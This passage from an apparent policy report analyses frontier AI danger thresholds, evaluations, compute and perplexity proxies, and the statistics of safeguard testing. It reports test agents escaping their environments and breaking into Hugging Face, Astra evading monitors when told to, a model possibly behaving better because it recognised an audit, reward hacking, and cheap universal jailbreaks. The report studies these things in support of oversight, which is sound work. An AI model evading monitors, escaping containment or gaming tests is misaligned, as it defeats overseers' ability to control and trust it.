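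OpenAI's security experts then tested Astra on a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised it for safety and checked its results, but could not give it ideas. Astra broke through the browser's defences in 29 hours, but the copy it attacked turned out to lack some of the protections in the public release. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that release. It went from an ordinary user's account to full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

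An outside security company also tested the model. The table combines results from OpenAI and from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*:

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench (OpenAI) | Exploit software similar to parts of OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| SRE-Bench (OpenAI) | Work out how a program functions without its source code, in up to four tries | 68.7% | 99.2% |
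| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Attack real products with no planted flaws | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Carry out a long attack with several stages | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic Challenges, evasion (Irregular) | Avoid detection | 51% | 52% |

Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. OpenAI's experts had seen Astra defeat two targets they considered hardened, but two may not count as "many", the word used in the definition. A reviewer who read the definition strictly could have left Astra at High, but OpenAI made the more cautious choice and rated it Critical on September 1.

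By then OpenAI had slowed the work. Earlier in the summer, agents running one of its hacking tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. From August 7 it also paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter rules on isolation, network access and monitoring. It restarted one large training run on August 28 and was still holding back some smaller ones when it announced the rating. Its framework calls for a halt at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI wrote the new requirements while work that met them continued.

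OpenAI released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the first warning. The safeguards had to cover both misuse by criminals and harmful actions that the model might take by itself. Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help when the prompts were designed to get around its training, compared with 59% for Sol. Refusals that fail about one time in 12 would not stop a persistent attacker, so OpenAI also runs separate systems that screen conversations and restrict suspicious accounts. Four outside companies found no serious way around the combined safeguards, but OpenAI's own automated searches found some, which it then took steps to block.

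OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning to catch harmful actions by the model itself, and can stop a task partway through. OpenAI concedes that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to try.

OpenAI reserved the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers and planned to extend them to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build an attack that demonstrates a flaw with ordinary access, and 92% with Daybreak Blue access.

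The catastrophes OpenAI planned for included a major intrusion into international financial systems with multibillion-dollar consequences, which is close to the payments example. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but gave no figure for the remaining risk.

In December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published stronger outside evidence for the rating. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with good security and no deliberately planted way in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took over the network in all 11 runs it completed, and that a technical problem stopped the twelfth. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Earlier in the year, the best model AISI had tested solved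 a much easier network in only three of ten attempts.

The institute considers the result support for the Critical rating, but it had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the model a head start, and reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The lack of defenders matters because avoiding detection is the one skill in the table at which Astra had hardly improved. In the payments event tree, the result is evidence about entry and spread, but not about whether alert staff would have expelled the attackers or restored payments within three days.

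### Biology: Claude Opus 4 and the uplift trials

Anthropic had faced a similar decision more than a year earlier. On May 22, 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stronger set of protections intended mainly to prevent misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The threshold for these protections was an earlier version of the threshold based on whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds.

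One of the tests was an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with people who do not. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, those with only the internet scored 25% on average, plus or minus 13 points, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, plus or minus 13. Anthropic reported an uplift of about 2.5 times, but the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3 at the outer ends of both ranges. The trial measured only plans, and a person who can write a good plan may still fail in a laboratory.

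Anthropic had ruled out that any earlier model had crossed the threshold. It decided that it could no longer do so for Claude Opus 4, and that it would need more study to determine whether the model had crossed it. It therefore released the model with tighter security against theft and with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen conversations and block a narrow range of dangerous material. A month later, OpenAI announced similar preparations as its own models approached its High threshold for biology.

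Two controlled trials published in early 2026 show why a firm answer was hard to get. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, researchers including staff of the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio gave novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval: 2.63 to 6.87).

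The effect was much weaker in laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a trial led by the research organisation Active Site, randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks with or without AI. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, or about four people against five. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical single task 1.4 times as likely, but their 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. The invented trial in the previous section had the same pattern, with progress on the stages but not on the whole project.

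A rough calculation from those percentages puts the true difference in completion rates between a fall of nine percentage points and a rise of six. That range excludes the 25-point rise that the Berkeley researchers would call intolerable, at least for novices using the models of that time, but not a near doubling of the number who finish. The participants worked in the summer of 2025, and newer models were already in use when the results came out.

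By September 2026, OpenAI was testing Astra against its Critical biological threshold, which concerns help for experts developing new threats. OpenAI introduced three tests based on unpublished experiments and kept an older one. Astra fell short of the indicative threshold on all four. In one, it had to predict how mutations would change a protein's behaviour, and it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. Astra did better on questions about why laboratory procedures had gone wrong, scoring 48%, above the 36% that marked the 80th percentile of 12 scientists with PhDs. That result is evidence for the lower High level, which OpenAI already guards against.

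These results are weaker evidence of safety than they appear. OpenAI consulted 14 outside experts on the thresholds for the new tests and admits that setting them is difficult. Astra scored zero on another test, which OpenAI has since retired, although the less capable Sol had scored 7.6%. A low score on that test therefore probably did not show a lack of ability.

In August 2026 Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in the protection provided by its chemical and biological classifiers, which it had not noticed earlier, according to a commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company raised its estimate of the risk from known weapons, though still to no higher than "low".

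### AI research: METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's threshold for AI research concerns how fast the company's models improve, so testing a single model cannot show whether Anthropic has crossed it. In February 2026, the company argued that the risk from automated research was very low, relying partly on a small staff survey in which it had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) found the company's evidence inadequate but accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

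Anthropic then gave METR much deeper access. From mid-August to late October, METR's researchers examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing and staffing data, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They did not try the unreleased models themselves. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports how much the estimate falls when the analysis includes other companies' models:

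| Analysis | New pace compared with the old |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about the difficulty of tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 times |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR found that most of the alternatives in the second row fitted the data about equally well. The company's progress had also been fairly slow for a while before the speedup, which may exaggerate the contrast.

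METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. Anthropic's definition also requires progress to be twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI. If the old pace was 1, the new pace is 1.9, and AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 0.9, then progress without it would now run at about 1.18. The actual pace is only 1.6 times that. With the same 80% share, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one to meet this requirement.

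Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simpler reading of the definition, in which progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious, finding it plausible that the models of July 15 had crossed it but agreeing that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

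In its public August report, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version that METR read gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a speedup above two was plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private figures. The public report would have been more informative if it had described the speedup as "roughly two".

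Anthropic's other figures are much larger because they measure different things. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that the code figure still implies researchers' effective output at least doubled, although some colleagues disagree. In informal polls in October, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already expressed disbelief at an earlier staff estimate of a fourfold productivity gain.

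Cotra offers a way to reconcile a twelvefold personal speedup with a twofold corporate one. Because better methods are only part of progress, they might have to improve two to three times as fast for the whole to double. Finding methods in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, a standard economic model gives:

speed of finding methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

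To triple that speed without extra computing power, researchers would have to work 3² = 9 times as fast. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because the easy ideas run out sooner. The result is close to the employees' own figure, but it depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computing power matter equally. If labour had a weight of only one third, tripling the speed would take 3³ = 27 times the labour. METR also treated the polls, in which employees voted with emoji, as very loose evidence.

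Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the researchers found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and say where the redactions mattered. Anthropic's reason, which is plausible, was that the details could help other developers go faster. Readers still have to trust METR. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR accepts no payment for its assessments but receives access and free use of models from AI companies.

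In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. As long as it maintains that it has not yet done so, it does not have to add the extra security and logging that the threshold triggers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the whole industry to slow down.

### Judgement and the burden of proof

None of the definitions settled the decision. OpenAI had to interpret "many", and Anthropic had to interpret "significantly". The threshold for AI research included a number, two, but this helped little because the estimates fell on both sides of it. A numerical threshold removes the need for judgement only when the measurement is precise enough to show whether a model is above or below it.

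In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects companies to apply such definitions loosely. He predicts that a company will change or otherwise ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and that it will treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed the threshold even if it technically hasn't. OpenAI's treatment of Astra fits the second prediction fairly well. Anthropic's repeated changes to its AI research threshold could fit the first, although the wording was unclear enough to need revising.

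The "cannot rule out" standard reverses the burden of proof in a plain if-then rule. A company applies extra safeguards until someone shows that the model lacks the dangerous ability, rather than waiting until someone shows that the model has it. This approach suits biology especially well because laboratory trials are so slow. OpenAI had moved toward it before Astra. After scores on hacking puzzles rose from 27% to 76% between August and November 2025, the company began planning as though each new model could reach the High level, as OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* explains.

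The approach also has drawbacks. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes block legitimate work, including network defense. A company can also decide case by case when to use the approach. In biology, Anthropic applied its protections because it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. In AI research, it thought it plausible that the speedup exceeded a factor of two but did not treat the threshold as crossed, although by the standard it used in 2025 it should have.

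A company could avoid this inconsistency by deciding in advance how sure it must be. It might treat a threshold as crossed unless the whole 95% interval lies below it. METR's main estimate would then count as a crossing even under the stricter reading, which requires about 2.7, because its interval extends to 2.8. This rule would cause false alarms, which seem acceptable for inexpensive measures like logging, but a company could reasonably ask for stronger evidence before halting development.

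### Whether the safeguards were ready

Companies mostly had protections for the public in place when they released the models. Anthropic switched on its classifiers with the release of Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI delayed Astra to finish its safeguards. The later gap in Anthropic's classifiers shows that a company has to keep checking its protections after release.

Protections inside the companies came later. OpenAI's retrospective tests suggested that its customer safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but the agents involved were being tested without them. *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's test agents escaped their environments at least three times in three weeks. The company had lowered the safeguards to measure what the models could do. Testing a dangerous ability therefore required strong containment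 before anyone knew how strong the ability was, but OpenAI tightened its containment only after the escapes.

Outside scrutiny also came late for the AI research threshold. METR's view that the July 15 models might have crossed it came out on November 5, almost four months later. If those models were helping to build their successors, some of the work that the threshold is meant to govern had already happened by then.

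## Compute and prediction error as thresholds

Testing a model on a replica of the payments network takes weeks and needs expert staff, so regulators want a quicker and easier way to decide which models to test. They use proxy thresholds, usually based on the number of computing operations used in training. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different proxy, based on how accurately a model predicts text.

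### Counting operations

Compute appeals to regulators because a developer can calculate it before training starts and an auditor can check it afterwards. Suppose the developer of the payments model uses 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, and each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The illustrative total is:

10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations

An auditor can compare this figure with a separate estimate. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text again comes to 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Auditors can estimate compute before a model is trained, but they can test its hacking ability only once it exists, and two auditors would be less likely to agree on the result of that test.

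The payments model falls between the two main legal lines:

| Operations | Law | What crossing the line triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | European Union's AI Act | The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the model |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The model counts as a frontier model, which brings in the duties on frameworks and incident reports |

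The European compute threshold creates only a presumption, which a provider can contest by arguing that its model is less capable than its compute suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. California's threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model, so a model below it does not qualify, however dangerous it is.

### How the lines erode

The American compute threshold is already too high to cover many of the models it was meant for. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, some of these models set new performance records. Anthropic has its own policy for testing such models, but a less careful developer could use similar methods and remain outside the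 Californian law.

Algorithmic progress lets developers get the same ability from less computing. In Anthropic's example of an ordinary year, methods become three times as efficient. At that pace, a competitor could build a model as capable as the payments model, and just as useful to the criminals, with about 10²⁵ operations a year later. Soon afterwards, it could do so with too few operations to cross even the European threshold.

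Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the US compute threshold for large developers from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. That would help, but if training methods become three times as efficient each year, they would offset the tenfold reduction in about two years (log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1). Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one training run, even if it did nothing to slow its research.

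He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies also use it to run experiments and generate training data. A limit on a company's total compute would cover this work, most of which falls outside a limit on a single training run.

### What prediction error measures

A language model first learns to predict text in a stage called pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and actions, to teach it to solve problems and behave like an assistant. Prediction error, or pretraining loss, measures how well the model learned to predict text in the first stage.

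Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the text so far and gives a probability to every possible next token. The score uses only the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With invented probabilities, and one token per word:

| Text so far | Actual next token | Probability | −ln(probability) |
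|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| I really | like | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The average of the last column, 2.30, is the cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity. For N tokens, the formula is:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Perplexity is e^L, which here is e^2.30, or 10. A model that always gave ten possible tokens a probability of 0.10 each would have the same perplexity. A better model that gave the same three tokens probabilities of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.08 would have a loss of 1.61 and a perplexity of 5.

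OpenAI measures its models on text from its own codebase, where much of the next token is easy to guess. Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, gives the two oldest figures below, and 机器之心 the two newest:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |

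### Pachocki's proposal

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published these measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) to argue that developers should compare models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. Perplexity summarises broad ability, and developers can measure it before the later stages of training begin. It also reflects improvements in pretraining methods, which a count of operations does not capture.

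In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68–0.7, but does not know what they will be. He also expects models to recognise tests more often and today's auditing methods to work less well. He therefore proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

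A log-perplexity of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, so a model in the window would be about as unsure as someone guessing a coin toss. That level is not dangerous in itself. Pachocki chose the window by extrapolating from recent progress, and he has not yet said exactly where the first limit should be or what would count as meeting the milestone.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses of the proposal, all of which its proposer acknowledges. Perplexity is hard to compare across companies, has no direct link to tests that people can act on, and leaves out progress after pretraining. Its lowest possible value is also unknown. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because some choices in a text, such as a programmer's name for a variable, are partly arbitrary.

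### The same skill in different tokens

The difficulty of comparing companies starts with the tokens. Each company's software splits text in its own way, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models give exactly the same probability to a 400-character passage, so that each has a total loss of 91. The numbers are illustrative:

| | Tokens in the passage | Loss per token | Loss per character |
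|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 0.91 | 0.23 |
| Model B | 130 | 0.70 | 0.23 |

Measured per token, A appears comparable to GPT-4 and B appears to have reached Pachocki's window, though they predict the passage equally well. When Davidmanheim raised this objection, OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for it would not be hard. Dividing by characters instead of tokens removes the difference in this example.

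Companies would also have to measure prediction error on the same text. Anthropic calculates its figures from its own data and in its own units, and its first Claude model scored 0.313 in March 2023. Anyone who applied a limit of 0.68 without converting it would conclude that Claude 1 was already far too capable. The shared text would have to stay secret so that developers couldn't train on it, so an independent evaluator would probably have to hold it.

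### Seven times faster

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Radar Digital reports METR's range for the speedup as four to ten times.

At the new pace, OpenAI would get from 0.732, its unreleased model's figure, to the top of Pachocki's window in two and a half months and to the bottom in four. At the old pace, the same improvement would take 17 to 28 months. If the new trend holds, companies have very little time to agree on a limit.

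The trend may not hold. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once, which would make much of the drop a one-time catch-up. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test text is small. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the curve.

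METR mainly cautions that improvement on broader measures of ability did not speed up by a similar amount. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's researchers later suggested a possible explanation, which is that models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, while a model taking a test may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. METR presents this explanation as a hypothesis, in a note that received less review than its usual reports.

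### Comparing loss with ability

The broader measure is usually the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a version of which METR used in its study of Anthropic. It uses item response theory, as the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain, a method that places models and tests on the same scale. In a typical version, a model of ability C taking a benchmark of difficulty D has an expected score of:

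1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The parameter *a* sets how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should get half the marks. Analysts fit all the abilities and difficulties together, so they can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests.

Loss and the ECI have each sped up without a matching change in the other. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, yet the best ECI score began rising almost twice as fast during that period, in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. In 2026, loss began improving much faster, and the ECI did not keep pace.

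Reinforcement learning explains much of the earlier gap, and it is the basis of Kaplan's main objection. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and comparing loss with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and 机器之心 report these results:

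| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, with almost the same loss. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound.

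An index also has limits. According to *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version relies mostly on private benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public scores. Anthropic also tested Claude in its best internal configuration but tested OpenAI's models in their public configurations. This could exaggerate Claude's lead over OpenAI's models, but it does not explain the gap between GPT-4.5 and o3.

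Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Using 19 open-weight reasoning models, Ivanov adjusted for differences in tokens and predicted each model's ECI score from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. If the result carries over to the leading companies, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The real slowdown could be smaller, because companies would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

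### Gaming the number

Kaplan also objects that a developer could easily make its loss look worse. It could change how it winds down pretraining, train partly toward a different objective, or leave the test text in an unfamiliar format. Customers wouldn't mind, because they aren't paying for pretraining loss. To lower an index score, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about it, which an auditor is more likely to catch.

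Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. If it gives Z a probability of zero, a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite, however capable it is. A very low probability would also distort the result. Suppose one token in 100 contains a Z and the model gives each of these tokens a probability of one in a million. Since −ln(10⁻⁶) is 13.8, these tokens add about 0.14 to the average loss, enough to make a model inside Pachocki's window look less capable than GPT-6.2 Astra.

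An auditor who examined the errors would notice a missing letter, but might not notice subtler changes. Larsen and colleagues still consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it is at least a concrete number. That is a reasonable argument for measuring perplexity, but a binding limit on it would give developers a much stronger reason to cheat than measurement alone.

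### Would a limit make models less safe?

Finally, Kaplan objects that a cap on pretraining would push companies toward smaller models with more reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. As evidence that stronger pretraining may help, he cites an automated audit of four recent models, in which misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

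This evidence is weak, as Kaplan partly concedes. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may simply have behaved better for the audit. The comparison is between models with weaker and stronger pretraining, so it also does not show what happens when a developer compensates for weaker pretraining with more reinforcement learning.

Stronger pretraining also carries a risk, which Pachocki wants to control, because it can make models harder to monitor. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for monitors to check. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitors to improve along with the models. Neither company has shown that its preferred balance of pretraining and reinforcement learning is safer, so limiting only pretraining would be risky.

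Their proposals are more similar than they seem from the argument, since Pachocki always meant to combine perplexity with other measurements. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Independent evaluators inside the companies would check models that outsiders cannot use, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to accept such evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive has also proposed that companies wait some days before using a new frontier model for AI research.

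Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed tracking how companies divide their compute, how much research AI does, and how well people oversee it. Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing, but worse than other ways of slowing development. Some critics would rather limit a company's total compute, so that it could not keep improving its methods while waiting for permission to train the next model.

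### A reason to look closer

Kaplan's figures are a strong argument against using loss alone to decide which models a company may build, but a much weaker one against using it to decide which models to test. A loss cap of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 for no good reason, while a trigger at the same level would only have required OpenAI to do some extra testing. A second trigger, at an AECI score of 140, would have required tests of o1 and o3.

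The proxies also become available at different times, so a regulator could use all of them and examine any model that crosses one:

| Proxy | When the developer knows it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Better methods |
| Pretraining loss | After pretraining | Gains from reinforcement learning |
| Capability index | After all training | A dangerous skill in one narrow area |

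None of these numbers measures risk. If the payments operator improved its backups, the risk from the model would fall, but the model's compute, loss and index score would stay the same. Two models with the same loss could also differ greatly in how useful they are to criminals if one developer had trained its model heavily to find software flaws.

A regulator should therefore set these thresholds low enough to catch some harmless models. A false alarm leads to a few weeks of testing, but a missed model might reach the criminals before anyone has tested it on the replica.

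## What tests can show about rare failures

If testers try 42 times to get past the payments model's safeguards and never succeed, the developer still cannot be sure that the next attempt would fail. It can calculate how high the safeguards' failure rate might still be, but the calculation depends on assumptions that are often false for AI, because attackers learn from one another and some models can detect when they are being tested.

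### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each independent trial. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound on p is the failure rate at which such a clean record would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3% after 100 trials without a failure. The true rate could be far lower, but lowering the bound to 0.3% would take 1,000 trials without a failure.

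The rule requires about three billion hours without a failure to show that an airplane meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A single airplane would need roughly 342,000 years of non-stop flight to reach that total. Even if 1,000 airplanes each flew 60,000 hours without such a failure, that would show only that the rate was below 1 in 20 million per hour.

In 1993, two papers addressed whether software engineers could get around this problem. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that no statistical method could get around it. One popular idea was to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the others could outvote a faulty one. The calculated reliability is very high, but only if the versions fail independently, and proving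 that they do would take an impractical amount of testing.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that if engineers know nothing else about a program, and it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that good engineering practice and other evidence could support a stronger claim, but not one close to the one-in-a-billion level.

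### Forty-two clean attempts

The payments developer has a much easier target. To meet the illustrative limit of 0.01 added catastrophes a year, its safeguards must remove about 93% of the added risk. If they either stop an attempt completely or have no effect on it, they can let through at most 7% of attempts. Testers could show this with 42 attempts and no successes, since 0.93⁴² is just under 0.05. If one attempt succeeded, they would need 66 attempts in total. If the model's effects on attempts, entry and spread rise and fall together, the safeguards can let through only 4%, and testers would need 74 attempts without a success to show that.

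An attempt here means everything one group does with the model to prepare one attack, which could take weeks and thousands of messages. Counting each request as an attempt would make the safeguards look much better than they are, since a persistent group can keep trying. To show that a group making 20 requests has less than a 7% chance of getting past the safeguards, testers would need 826 test requests without a failure.

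Published figures are often for single attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, puts the chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards against chemical misuse at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Over 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 25% for Astra and 69% for Neon.

### Attackers who learn

The rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the failure rate stays the same. Criminals violate both assumptions, because they abandon methods that fail and share those that work.

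Suppose there are 1,000 plausible ways to disguise a forbidden request, and only one gets past the safeguards. Testers who try 42 at random have a 96% chance of missing it. If they miss it, they would report a failure rate below 7%, which is correct because the true rate is 0.1%. Then a criminal works through the whole list and posts the successful method online. By the next day, nearly every attempt succeeds, although neither the model nor its safeguards have changed.

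Jailbreaks are unusual ways of prompting a model that bypass its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on almost any forbidden request. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes how researchers combined simple, public techniques to find tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models.

It may be more useful to measure how much it costs to find a jailbreak. The research organisation FAR.AI did this in July 2026 for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), testing four models under identical conditions. Finding a jailbreak cost less than $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. That cost is negligible for a gang hoping to extort millions from a payments operator. Measuring cost also avoids having to treat attackers as random trials, although the cost can fall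 as soon as someone finds a cheaper method. Withstanding these tests doesn't guarantee that a model is secure, since AI Frontiers mentions a jailbreak that got Sol to help with cyberattacks.

### When the test is too easy or the testers too weak

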